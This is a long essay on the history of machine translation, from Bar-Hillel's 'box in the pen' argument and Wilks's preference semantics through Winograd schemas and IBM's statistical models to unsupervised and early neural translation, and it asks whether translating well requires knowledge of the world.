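Yorick Wilks tried to show that a machine could translate with far less knowledge than an encyclopaedia contains. *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English* (Wilks, 1975) described a working program that translated English paragraphs into French. The program represented each meaning of a word by a formula built from 70 basic elements, such as MAN for a human being, THING for a physical object and STUFF for a substance. The formula for "drink" specified an action that an animate being preferably does to a liquid. Because this was only a preference, the program could still accept a sentence in which a car drinks petrol. When a sentence had several readings, the program kept the one that satisfied the most preferences.

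In *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence*, Wilks (1979) worked out on paper how this would apply to the box. The preferred contents of a playpen are children, and those of a writing pen are liquid. A box is a physical object, like a child, whereas a liquid is a substance, so the playpen reading satisfies more preferences and is chosen. Wilks mentioned another method, a scale of sizes on which a writing pen might be 2, a box 4 and a playpen 5, but rejected it as ad hoc.

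The table applies the three methods to Bar-Hillel's two sentences and to two new ones. It assumes that a cartridge counts as a physical object and is small enough to fit in either kind of pen.

| Sentence | A reader's choice | Thesaurus with grammar | Wilks's preferences | Size scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box was in the pen | playpen | playpen | playpen | playpen |
| The inkstand was in the pen | playpen | playpen | playpen | playpen |
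| The ink was in the pen | writing pen | playpen | writing pen | undecided |
| The cartridge was in the pen | writing pen | playpen | playpen | undecided |

Every method gets the famous sentence right, so that sentence alone cannot show which methods are good. Wilks's preferences do better than the thesaurus on the ink sentence but fail on the cartridge sentence, which also requires knowing that some writing pens hold cartridges.

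Wilks's more persuasive example is "The soldiers fired at the women, and we saw several of them fall". French uses a masculine pronoun for the soldiers and a feminine one for the women, so the translator has to know who fell. The program used a rule that people who are hurt tend to fall down. The rule is not always true, but it is very general, and a few rules like it might cover many sentences. This counts against the third premise, that translation requires an encyclopaedia.

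But other cases seem to need very specific facts. Wilks also discussed a shopper who puts soap in a basket and chocolate in a pocket, then blushes at the cash desk and says "I didn't mean to take it". A reader has to know that shoppers do not normally put goods in their pockets to see that "it" is the chocolate. The more general rule that shoppers put goods in containers would not help, since a pocket is a container too.

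Wilks also questioned the second premise. In "He paddled down the river in a canoe", the man is in the canoe and the river is not. Some linguists would say that going on rivers is part of the meaning of "canoe", while many artificial intelligence researchers would call it a fact about the world. Wilks thought there was probably no clear philosophical line between the two. If so, the necessity claim cannot depend on a sharp division between knowing a language and knowing the world. The pen sentence is better evidence for the claim than the canoe sentence, because few dictionaries would give the size of a pen relative to a toy box.

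### Knowledge by hand

The most direct response to Bar-Hillel was to start giving programs knowledge of the world. In knowledge-based translation, researchers build a model of objects, events and their relations, and the program uses it to work out what a text means before expressing that meaning in another language. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, accepted all of Bar-Hillel's premises, including that a complete store of world knowledge is unattainable, but argued that the store need not be complete because a partial model can still be useful.

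A partial model could resolve many ambiguities, and that might be enough by Bar-Hillel's own standard of averages, but in practice it was not. Macklovitch reported in 1995 that everyone in the field now agreed that a system for unrestricted text needed some encyclopaedic knowledge, but that the systems that reasoned from it were still more or less toys. He estimated that machine translation had at most 5% of the world market. It competed well with human translators only in narrow fields or where customers would accept lower quality.

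Nirenburg saw a possible solution that did not require finishing the model. The best chess programs of the time used little knowledge of strategy, yet they consistently beat programs built on such knowledge and played grandmasters on equal terms. He asked how much more complex translation was than chess, and suspected that the statistical methods of the day would not be enough.

### How translation came to be "AI-complete"

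Researchers call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require general human-level intelligence, so a machine that could solve it could also do everything else artificial intelligence aims at. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation, where proofs show that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others.

Translation acquired the label by a less rigorous route. According to Wilks, Bar-Hillel and the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky agreed that a machine had to understand a text to translate it well. Bar-Hillel concluded that the goal was impossible, while Minsky saw understanding as the work to be done. In 1971, Bar-Hillel wrote that there was almost general agreement on the need for understanding. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, also blamed a lack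 of understanding for the failures of the 1950s and 1960s: "the computer didn't know what it was talking about". If understanding in turn needs everything that people know, then translation needs all of human intelligence.

Davis (2016) came somewhat closer to a proof in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, observing that whenever one language requires a distinction that another leaves out, somebody can write a sentence in which only background knowledge supplies it. A writer can make the choice of pronoun depend on the answer to almost any question. In "Alice and Barbara bet Jim and Mark that 91 was a prime number, and they lost," for example, the women lost because 91 is 7 × 13, so French needs *elles*, the feminine "they". If 91 is replaced with 97, which is prime, the men lost, and French needs *ils*.

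This supports calling translation AI-complete if a machine has to translate every possible sentence correctly, but not if it only has to match a human translator on ordinary documents. Few documents contain a pronoun whose translation depends on arithmetic, and some human translators would get 91 wrong. People who called translation AI-complete often applied conclusions about the first task to the second, as Bar-Hillel had done when he generalized from one sentence to the quality of translation as a whole.

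### The councilmen and the women

Researchers could also use pronouns to test the second premise by experiment. Terry Winograd's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a program that discussed a table of toy blocks in English. Its preface contains two sentences that begin "The city councilmen refused to give the women a permit for a demonstration". One ends "because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen, and the other ends "because they advocated revolution", where "they" means the women.

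The sentences began as an example about translation. Winograd explained that a language like French has separate masculine and feminine words for "they", so a computer translating into it has to choose, and a wrong choice changes the meaning. To choose correctly, the computer needs to know that councillors usually favour law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries.

People now usually quote a different version, from Winograd's 1972 book. Davis recounts that Winograd changed "women" to "demonstrators" there, which made the right reading clearer but lost the point about French, because the usual French words for councillors and demonstrators are both masculine and *ils* is correct either way. Davis also quotes the thesis version with "advocated violence", but the revised thesis of January 1971 has "advocated revolution". This matters a little for a test, since "revolution" gives a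 program an extra word to associate with demonstrators.

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed turning such sentences into a general test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, but the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

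The pair must also be hard to solve with simple tricks. Davis rejects "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic" because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program could solve it by checking which adjectives go with which nouns. The trophy and suitcase pair avoids this problem because both objects can be large or small.

In *Schémas Winograd en français*, Amsili and Seminck (2017) adapted the collection into French and described the schemas as designed to be AI-complete. They found that their versions resisted simple statistical methods and were mostly unambiguous to the people they tested. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page that introduces the test, argues that a program which fails it "clearly has serious gaps in its understanding". That may well be true, but passing the test would not prove that a program has no gaps.

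The organisers held a contest in 2016. For the first round, they edited passages from works of fiction, including a book by P. G. Wodehouse, according to their website, Commonsense Reasoning. The encyclopaedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that the best of the four entrants scored 58%.

### Schemas in translation

In the same year, Davis proposed applying the schemas to translation again. His method replaces single people with groups of men and women. In one example, Fred and George knock on Jane and Susan's door, but "they did not answer" or "they did not get an answer". The correct French pronoun is *elles* in the first version, for the women, and *ils* in the second, for the men. Davis found that 33 of the 144 published schemas could plausibly be converted this way. Another eleven work from French into English, because *son* and *sa* can each mean either "his" or "her".

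The translation programs of July 2016 failed on much simpler sentences. Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" into French with the masculine *ils*, though the girls are the only people in the sentence. Davis could not construct any English sentence that led a program to use a feminine plural pronoun in any language. The programs would therefore have failed the schemas whatever facts about the world they contained, so their failure was almost no evidence about whether good translation requires such facts.

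Three and a half years later, the test had become more informative. In *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, Davis (2020) tested Google Translate and DeepL on 37 pairs based on 23 schemas. The figures count pairs.

| Result in French | Google Translate | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences right | 3 | 4 |
| Same pronoun in both, so one right and one wrong | 33 | 32 |
| Both sentences wrong | 0 | 1 |
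| One right, the other right without a pronoun | 1 | 0 |

Each program chose the right pronoun in about 55% of the sentences, close to what guessing would achieve. But the programs got both sentences right in only three or four of the 37 pairs. Tossing a coin for each pronoun would get both right in a quarter of the pairs, or about nine. The programs scored lower because they nearly always used the same pronoun in both sentences, regardless of the word that should have changed it. Testing in pairs reveals this problem, because a program that always uses the same pronoun in both sentences can get half of the single sentences right but none of the pairs.

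Some of the successes were fragile too. DeepL chose the right pronoun in both versions of a sentence in which Joan and Susan try to telephone Jim and Mark, but when Davis swapped the women's names with the men's, it used the masculine *ils* in both.

ContraPro, a much larger test that Müller, Rios and colleagues published in 2018, has 12,000 examples from film and television subtitles in which English "it" becomes German *er*, *sie* or *es*. The program scores the correct German sentence and copies with the wrong pronoun, without having to translate anything itself, and passes if it gives the correct sentence the highest probability. In most of the examples, the noun that "it" refers to is in an earlier sentence. ContraPro therefore mainly tests whether a program can use context and German grammatical gender, and tests knowledge of the world much less.

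WinoMT, by Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), uses sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine word for "doctor". The test covered six systems and eight target languages, and all the systems made errors that followed gender stereotypes about jobs. Here a rough fact about the world, that doctors are more likely than nurses to be men, leads to the wrong answer. A translator needs to know such facts and also recognize when the text overrides them.

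Wino-X (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) comes closest to Davis's proposal. It matches English schemas with German, French and Russian ones in which choosing the right pronoun requires common sense. The specialised translation systems that Emelin and Sennrich tested performed close to chance and mostly failed to identify the words that determine the right pronoun.

### How the challenge fell

By the time Wino-X appeared, language models had already beaten the original English challenge. Researchers had trained these models further on similar pronoun problems, including about 44,000 written by paid members of the public. By 2019 several such models scored above 90%. In 2016 Davis had thought it possible that the Romance languages would lose their genders, or that English would replace every other language, before a machine could do this.

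Kocijan, Davis and colleagues reviewed this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). They concluded that models had beaten the test without solving the problem of common-sense reasoning, and that flaws in the test might explain part of their success. Its designers had wrongly assumed that only a program with general common sense could do well. Some schemas contained word associations that gave away the answer, and the models learned which cues to use by training on thousands of similar problems.

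The result still counts against part of Bar-Hillel's argument. A program that picks the right noun in nine schemas out of ten, including many it was not trained on, has some way of determining which object fits inside another and who helps whom. Nobody programmed this ability in as a list of facts, though it may be a patchy substitute for knowledge.

The pen sentence is now nearly useless as a test. Researchers have quoted it for more than sixty years, usually with the right answer and the reason for it, so both are very probably in the training text of any model trained on a large part of the internet. Suppose a model with a good grasp of sizes and uses would translate it correctly with probability 0.99, and a model without one would do so with probability 0.95 because the answer is in its training text. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. The councilmen, the trophy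 and the other published schemas have the same problem. New sentences in matched pairs, such as the ones about the ink and the cartridge, are a much better test as long as they stay out of the training text.

### What survives

Bar-Hillel's first two premises are correct. Some sentences have one right translation for any competent reader, and that reader finds it by using facts that are not in the text. Wilks's doubt about where to draw the line between language and the world changes what people should call these facts, but a translator still needs them or something that serves the same purpose. Bar-Hillel never showed that such sentences are common enough to keep a machine from translating as well as the average human translator.

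The third premise was too strong, because general rules and clues elsewhere in the text can often replace an encyclopaedia. The claim that good translation requires knowledge of the world is therefore fairly safe if that knowledge includes any information, in any form, that leads a program to interpret "pen" as a playpen when it holds a box and as a writing pen when it holds ink. The claim is much more doubtful if "knowledge of the world" means a store of explicit facts with rules for reasoning about them.

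In the fourth premise, Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write the knowledge in by hand. On that assumption he was probably right, since researchers who spent years writing such models agreed that they could never complete one. He gave little thought to whether a machine might learn much of the knowledge from text. In the 1959 version he did list "machines that will learn to translate" among the problems worth studying. But in the report of the same year, he advised anyone who wanted high quality never to let a machine make decisions "on purely frequential reasons", however reliable the frequencies were.

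## Translating by counting, without a model of meaning

Bar-Hillel warned against letting a machine decide by frequencies, an idea as old as the field. *Translation*, Weaver's memorandum of July 1949, proposed that computers might translate by using the statistical regularities of text. Some forty years later, a group at IBM built a system that did so. It translated about half of a small set of test sentences acceptably, although it contained no information about the things the sentences described.

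### Weaver's cipher and Weaver's mask

Weaver began with a story from the Second World War about a mathematician, whom he called P, who had learned Turkish in Istanbul. A colleague who had worked out a way of breaking codes asked P for a message to try it on. P wrote about 100 words in Turkish, replaced letters such as *ç* and *ğ* with plain ones, and turned the text into a column of five-digit numbers. The next day the colleague brought back a string of letters and said that the method had apparently failed, but once the letters were split into words and slightly corrected, they were P's message. The colleague did not know Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish.

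Weaver guessed that the method relied on how often letters and letter combinations occur, and that these patterns are partly the same in all languages. He had already suggested in 1947 treating a Russian article as English coded in "some strange symbols" and decoding it.

The story shows that someone can recover a text without understanding it, since the colleague did not even realise the attempt had worked. But the recovered text was in Turkish, so an English reader would still have needed a translator. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, says that Weaver confused deciphering with translating, which is easy to do because codebreakers often do both. DuPont, in *The Cryptological Origins of Machine Translation*, partly defends Weaver by arguing that his proposal belongs with codebreaking rather than decryption. Decryption exactly reverses a cipher, while codebreaking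 is guesswork that can always go wrong. The comparison with translation works better on that reading, because a guess, like a translation, can be roughly right.

Weaver's other image was a mask with a hole in it, laid over a page. If the hole shows one word at a time, a reader cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". If it also shows N words on either side, and N is large enough, the meaning becomes clear. Weaver mainly wanted to know the smallest N that gives the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases. He expected N to be zero for some mathematical articles and very low for chemistry or engineering.

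A machine could not store every possible context. Even with a vocabulary of only 2,000 words and five words of context on each side, there are 2,000¹¹ possible sequences of eleven words, or about 2 × 10³⁶. Weaver called such numbers "horrifying" and hoped for a reasonable way around them. Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation took up Weaver's question of how much context was needed in *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context* (1950). Kaplan's readers identified a word's meaning nearly as well from one or two words on each side as from the whole sentence. But because they were people, they could combine those few words with everything else they knew.

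Weaver thought that a translation process with a stated rate of error was almost surely attainable, though he considered perfection "almost surely unattainable". Only a count of errors can show whether a machine meets this goal, which differs from the one Bar-Hillel attacked.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener was sceptical from the start. In a letter of 30 April 1947, he told Weaver that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their connotations too extensive, for a mechanical translation scheme to be very promising. He added that even Basic English, a simplified English with a small vocabulary, makes words like "get" carry many meanings. Weaver answered that a computer could store every two-word combination of 2,000 words, such as "get up", as if it were a single word, and that this would take only four million entries.

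Wiener was right that words do not correspond one to one, but a statistical system can give a word several translations, each with its own probability. Connotations are harder to handle, and Weaver was pessimistic about literary translation. He also put more hope in a common base beneath all languages than in counting. He compared this base to a basement under separate towers.

### A formula from speech recognition

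Hardly anyone pursued the statistical idea for the next few decades. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1969 that the notion of the "probability of a sentence" was "entirely useless" (quoted in Ney 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*). The IBM group thought the real obstacles had been slow computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

The group came to translation from speech recognition. Its head, Jelinek, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that he and Robert Mercer discussed new uses for its methods on walks after lunch. They settled on two candidates, translation and the stock market, and started on translation in 1987. They chose French because it is fairly close to English and the Canadian parliament keeps its proceedings, known as Hansard, in both languages. None of the group spoke French, so four of them took a short intensive course.

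A speech recogniser looks for the sentence that is most likely to have produced a given sound. The IBM group treated a French sentence *f* in the same way, as if an English sentence *e* had gone down a bad telephone line and come out in French. The program has to find the most probable *e* given *f*. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) ÷ P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the *e* that maximizes P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) is the language model, which measures how probable *e* is as a piece of English. P(f | e) is the translation model, which measures the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*. The translation model mainly helps the program choose words, and the language model helps it put them in order.

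Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, tested a language model on its own. They split 38 English sentences of ten words or fewer into separate words and used the model to find the most probable order. The model based each word's probability only on the two words before it. It restored 24 sentences exactly and another eight with the same meaning. The other six were garbage. For example, "In our organization research has two missions" came back as "In our missions research organization has two". Counts of three-word sequences therefore contain much of the information needed to order the words of a short English sentence.

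### Learning a dictionary from two pairs of sentences

The translation model is harder to build, because parallel text does not show which word corresponds to which. The program could estimate the probabilities by counting if the words were already paired, but pairing them requires the probabilities. The expectation-maximisation algorithm therefore starts with a guess and improves the pairings and the probabilities in turn.

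Brown and colleagues set out the mathematics in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). In IBM Model 1, the simplest of their five models, the probability of a French sentence with m words, given an English sentence with l words, is

P(f | e) = ε ÷ (l + 1)ᵐ × ∏ⱼ Σᵢ t(fⱼ | eᵢ)

Here t(fⱼ | eᵢ) is the probability that the English word eᵢ produces the French word fⱼ, and ε is a constant for the length of the French sentence. The sum runs over the words in the English sentence plus a "null" word, which accounts for French words without an English counterpart. The product runs over the words in the French sentence.

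Suppose the whole training text is two pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". This example leaves out the null word to keep the arithmetic short.

1. At the start, each English word is equally likely to produce each of the three French words, so every t is 1/3.
2. The program shares out each French word between the two English words in its pair, in proportion to the current values of t. These are all equal, so every share is a half.
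3. It adds up the shares. "The" receives half of *la* from each pair, which makes 1, plus half of *maison* and half of *fleur*. The total is 2, so t(la | the) is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. "House" receives half of *la* and half of *maison*, so t(maison | house) is also 0.5.
4. In the second round, *la* still divides equally. But *maison* now has a probability of 0.25 from "the" and 0.5 from "house", so a third of it goes to "the" and two thirds to "house".
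5. "The" now has 1 of *la* and a third each of *maison* and *fleur*, so t(la | the) is 1 ÷ 5/3 = 0.6. "House" has half of *la* and two thirds of *maison*, so t(maison | house) is 2/3 ÷ 7/6 = 4/7.

| Round | *la* from "the" | *maison* from "the" | *maison* from "house" | *la* from "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
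| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct translations approach 1. This happens because "the" and *la* occur together in both pairs, which leaves "house" as the better explanation for *maison*. The program uses no information about houses or flowers, so if each word were replaced with its own arbitrary number, the probabilities in the table would not change.

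Model 1 also ignores word order. It gives *la maison* the same probability whether the English is "the house" or "house the", and only the language model makes the program choose "the house".

### What the IBM system could do

The 1990 system also modeled how many French words an English word produces and where they go in the sentence. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues estimated 81 million probabilities from 40,000 pairs of Hansard sentences. The most probable translations of "the" were *le* (0.610) and *la* (0.178), as a dictionary would suggest. But the most probable translation of "hear" was *bravo* (0.992), while the verb *entendre*, "to hear", had a probability of only 0.005.

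This is because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to show approval, while French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". The probability is right for that parliament but would cause serious translation errors in a text about deafness. The program's probabilities reflected the custom, but the program had no representation of a parliament, a member or a shout.

The group tested translation from French into English with a system limited to the 1,000 most common English words in Hansard and 1,700 French words. The system translated 73 new sentences from Hansard.

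| Result | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Identical to the official English version | 4 |
| Same meaning in different words | 18 |
| Legitimate translation, but different in meaning from the official version | 13 |
| Sensible English, but not a translation of the French | 11 |
| Ungrammatical | 27 |

The group counted the first 35 as reasonable, or 48%, which is slightly generous. Its example of a legitimate translation turns *J'ai reçu cette demande en effet* into "I have received this request in effect", but *en effet* means "indeed". Counting only the sentences that kept the official meaning gives 30%. Still, the output was useful as a draft. Correcting all 73 sentences took 776 keystrokes, while typing the official translations from scratch would have taken 1,916.

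The group openly acknowledged the model's weaknesses. The model could not treat "to go" as a unit that produces *aller*, so it derived *aller* from "go" and nothing from "to". It did not connect *va*, *vais* and *vont* as forms of *aller*. It also treated a sentence as a string of words without structure.

### The hostile review

In 1988, before it had any translations to show, the group submitted a paper to COLING, a major conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek later printed part of what he called the "rejection review". The anonymous reviewer wrote that by 1950 the field had "universally recognized" the statistical approach as mistaken, that "the crude force of computers is not science", and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference.

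Despite Jelinek's phrase, Brown, Cocke and colleagues' paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (1988), did appear in the conference proceedings. They acknowledged that their system, less than a year old, could not yet translate, and said they were avoiding any intermediate language to encode the "meaning" of the text. They also accepted that only a working machine could refute the many objections to their plan.

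The reviewer was right to complain about the lack of results but wrong about the history. Nobody had refuted the approach by 1950, because it had not yet been possible to try it. Weaver had circulated his memorandum only in July 1949, and at least one researcher, Gilbert King, was still writing about statistical translation in 1956.

By 1992 the field took the IBM group seriously enough to devote a conference in Montreal to the dispute. The organisers called the two sides empiricists, who estimated translations from data, and rationalists, who wrote rules based on linguistic theory. Christine Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* describes the closing debate, in which each speaker had to defend the other side's methods.

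Geoffrey Sampson, speaking for the rationalists, asked why anyone should feed Hansard to a computer and wait for it to discover that "starred" corresponds to *marquées d'un astérisque*, when people already knew this. Kenneth Church, also arguing for the rationalists, said that the statisticians' wrong answers were "quite cheap". Ron Kaplan replied for the empiricists that nobody would ever manage to describe everything inside a language, but that anyone could compare a system's behaviour with people's. Martin Kay, summing up, thought both sides looked at too little, since a proper empiricism would also study how people interpret translations and when a translation is appropriate.

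Kaplan's test is a good one for engineers, but it measures only a system's output. A system could pass it without having anything linguists would recognise as knowledge of a language, which is partly why the IBM work alarmed them.

### Stone soup

Yorick Wilks, whose own program resolved ambiguities with hand-written preferences, gave the rationalists' keynote in Montreal and later published the argument as *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994). In the folk tale, a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and then keeps asking for vegetables to improve it. Wilks said IBM was doing the same. When its purely statistical system stopped improving at about 40% of sentences acceptably translated, the group added tables of word forms, labels for word senses and other linguistic knowledge. The "French Room" in the title was a joke about a system that translated French without "a glimmering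 of understanding".

The IBM group's own descriptions support him on the facts. DellaPietra and DellaPietra (1994) wrote in *Candide*, a summary of the project, that its philosophy was to combine statistics from parallel text with linguistic knowledge from human experts. Berger (1994), introducing the same system in its fifth year, admitted that it was still far from fully automatic, high-quality translation. In tests by DARPA, the US defence research agency, Candide did well but significantly worse than SYSTRAN, a commercial rule-based system, on texts that neither had trained on. Candide's quality also varied much more from text to text.

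Wilks asked whether purely statistical translation had a natural limit, and gave several reasons to think it did, some of them weak. For example, he noted that English is about 50% redundant, meaning that people can guess about half of the words in an unknown sentence, and suggested that this might explain why IBM got 40–50% of sentences right. But there is no reason why the share of words that people can guess should limit the share of sentences that a machine translates acceptably.

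His better argument was that IBM's language model covered three words at a time, while every language has connections between words further apart. He returned to his sentence about the soldiers who fire at the women, in which several people fall, and could not imagine how a serious statistical method would determine that the women fell. He acknowledged that any such pattern would show up in the statistics of a large enough collection of text, but thought the calculation would be impractical. If chains of 75,000 words were possible, he wrote, generating whole novels would be trivial.

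Engineers soon began counting sequences longer than three words. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants and colleagues at Google counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text, and the translations kept improving as the text grew. By then, systems also stored short phrases as units, which handled cases like "to go". But in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003), Koehn, Och and Marcu had found that phrases longer than three words added little. This is close to what Kaplan found in 1950 and suggests that most ordinary choices in translation depend on words very close by.

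The editors of *Words and Intelligence I* (2007), a collection of Wilks's papers, thought that events had largely proved him right about the soup, because statistical translation had moved towards richer linguistic structure. They were admirers preparing the volume for his retirement, but Jelinek said something similar two years later. He said that the statistical approach was clearly dominant, that linguists' knowledge went in "wherever it fits", and that the problem was very far from solved. Wilks's argument holds for the systems of his day, but it does not establish that the extra ingredients had to come from linguists, and the neural networks that replaced these systems did without most of them.

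### Why counts fail on the pen

The sentence "The box was in the pen" shows the limits of these systems. To translate it into French, a system using the IBM formula looks for the French sentence with the largest P(French) × P(English | French). Suppose its language model covers three words at a time, and the system must translate "pen" as either *parc* (playpen, but also park) or *stylo* (writing pen).

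| | *parc* | *stylo* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word after *dans le* ("in the") | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Probability that it corresponds to "pen" | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.000002 | 0.000008 |

The odds favor *stylo* four to one, so the system puts the box inside a writing pen. If the training text mentioned parks more often, making *parc* ten times as common after *dans le*, the system would give the right answer for a bad reason. In both cases, the word "box" doesn't affect the choice. The system would make the same choice for "The ink was in the pen", so it must get one of the two sentences wrong.

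A five-word model does reach back from *parc* to *boîte* ("box"), but this helps only if the training text contains enough examples of boxes in playpens, or of something the system can treat as equivalent. This is the same problem Weaver described when he called the number of possible phrases "horrifying". More text makes the gaps smaller, but there are always far more possible word sequences than any text contains.

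Pronouns had the same problem. In July 2016, Google's program, which was still a statistical system, used a masculine French pronoun for the girls who sang and danced. The noun that determined the gender was five words earlier in the sentence, and the masculine form was more common.

### Translation without parallel text

All these systems depended on millions of sentences that people had already translated. One could argue that the translators had done the understanding and the machine merely reused it. In 2017 two groups removed that objection for some languages by training systems on French and English texts that were not translations of each other. These systems were neural networks, but they still started from which words tend to appear near each other.

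The method first gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, working on each language separately, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Cat" ends up nearer to "dog" than to "Tuesday", and *chat* nearer to *chien* than to *mardi*. If the distances between words follow roughly the same pattern in both languages, a program can rotate one set of vectors to line up with the other, then translate each word as the nearest word in the other language.

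Conneau, Lample and colleagues described one way of finding the rotation in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017).

1. One network tries to tell rotated English vectors from real French ones. The program adjusts the rotation until the network can no longer do so reliably.
2. The program collects the pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours and treats them as a provisional dictionary.
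3. It then calculates the rotation W that brings those pairs closest together, which means minimising ‖WX − Y‖, where X and Y hold the vectors of the paired words. It can repeat this with the improved dictionary.

The first suggestion was correct for about 82% of test words translated from English into Spanish or French, as accurate as the same method when it started with a real dictionary. It was correct for 44% of words into Russian and 32.5% into Chinese.

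To get from words to sentences, the systems used back-translation. A rough French–English system turns a real French sentence into bad English, and the English–French system then learns to recover the original French from it. The English input may be poor, but the French target is always a sentence a person wrote. The two systems improve each other as the process repeats in both directions.

These are scores into or out of French on a standard news test. BLEU is multiplied by 100 here, as is usual.

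| System | Parallel sentences used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues, 2017, French to English | none | 15.6 |
| Artetxe and colleagues, 2017, French to English | 100,000 | 21.8 |
| Lample and colleagues, 2017, English to French | none | 15.1 |
| Lample and colleagues, 2018, English to French | none | 28.1 |
| Google's Transformer, 2017, English to French | about 36 million | 41.8 |

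The 2017 scores were low, but any score well above zero was remarkable for a system trained without any example translations. One year later, the best score for such a system was about two thirds of the Transformer's.

DuPont describes how the ninth-century scholar al-Kindi broke ciphers by ranking the symbols in a coded message by frequency and matching them with the ranking of letters in ordinary text. He did not need a copy of the original message. Unsupervised translation similarly matches two patterns that arose separately, without needing paired translations, but it uses distances between words instead of letter frequencies.

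Unsupervised dictionary induction works only if the two languages have similar patterns of word use. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić reran the method of Conneau and colleagues and got 82% accuracy for English–Spanish but almost zero for English–Finnish and English–Estonian. Hungarian, a relative of Finnish, reached 45%, so distance between languages was not the whole explanation. Starting from words spelled the same in both languages raised accuracy to 28% for Finnish and 31% for Estonian. For unsupervised translation of whole sentences, Guzmán and colleagues (2019) reported BLEU scores below 1 out of 100 for Nepali and Sinhala.

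The method also broke down between English and Spanish when the two collections of text were about different kinds of subject, which helps explain why it works at all. English and Spanish newspapers have similar patterns because their writers describe much the same world, with similar interests. The system has no model of that world, but the text it learns from contains a lot of information about it. "Translation without a model of meaning" is a fair description of the method only if it does not imply that this information is missing.

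### How much a passable translation shows

Before 1990, an observer might reasonably have thought that a machine without understanding had only a 5% chance of translating an ordinary sentence passably. If a machine with understanding would succeed 90% of the time, a passable translation was strong evidence of understanding, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. IBM's system and its successors showed that 5% was much too low. If the right figure is 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, but the evidence must have become weaker, because anyone could inspect the IBM system and see that it consisted of word probabilities and counts of short sequences.

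This does not persuade someone who defines understanding by outputs alone. By that definition, the IBM system understood French to the extent that it could translate it, so a little understanding is easy to achieve. Word vectors are a less clear case than IBM's tables, because a set of points with "cat" near "dog" might count as a very crude picture of the world.

The results also weaken the claim that translating ordinary sentences requires knowledge of the world. The success of such short sequences suggests that many sentences in parliamentary debates and news can be translated without that knowledge in any form Bar-Hillel would have recognised.

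The results of counting systems show much less about sentences like the one about the pen. The systems mostly failed on these, or succeeded by luck, so their record gives no reason to think a machine without understanding is more likely than previously thought to resolve a hard ambiguity. A correct answer to a new sentence of this kind is therefore still much stronger evidence of understanding than a passable translation of an ordinary one. But the failure of short counts is not evidence that every method based on text must fail on such sentences. Wilks, who could not imagine a statistical method that would work out that the women fell, was thinking of chains of three words.

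## From translation systems to general language models

Neural networks removed the limit of three or five words, because they can use every word of a sentence to choose the next word of its translation. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers developed these networks largely for translation, and large language models now use the same basic design. This history partly supports a causal version of the forecasting claim, that work on translation led to general ability. Translation researchers produced the design, but general ability came from training it on a different task, and since about 2020 advances in general models have improved translation more than advances in translation have improved general models.

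### One vector for a whole sentence

In 2014 several groups built translation systems from two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le described one in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*.

1. The encoder takes the source words one at a time. After each word it calculates a new vector from that word and the previous vector.
2. The final vector, c, has to represent the whole sentence.
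3. The decoder uses c and the words it has already produced to calculate how probable each word in its vocabulary is as the next one.
4. It adds a probable word to the translation and repeats step 3 until the sentence is complete.

Training adjusts both networks together to make the human translations in the parallel text more probable. Unlike IBM's system, this one needs no table of word pairs or separate language model. It scored 34.8 BLEU translating from English into French. When the group used it to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from a statistical system, the score rose to 36.5, close to the best result of the time.

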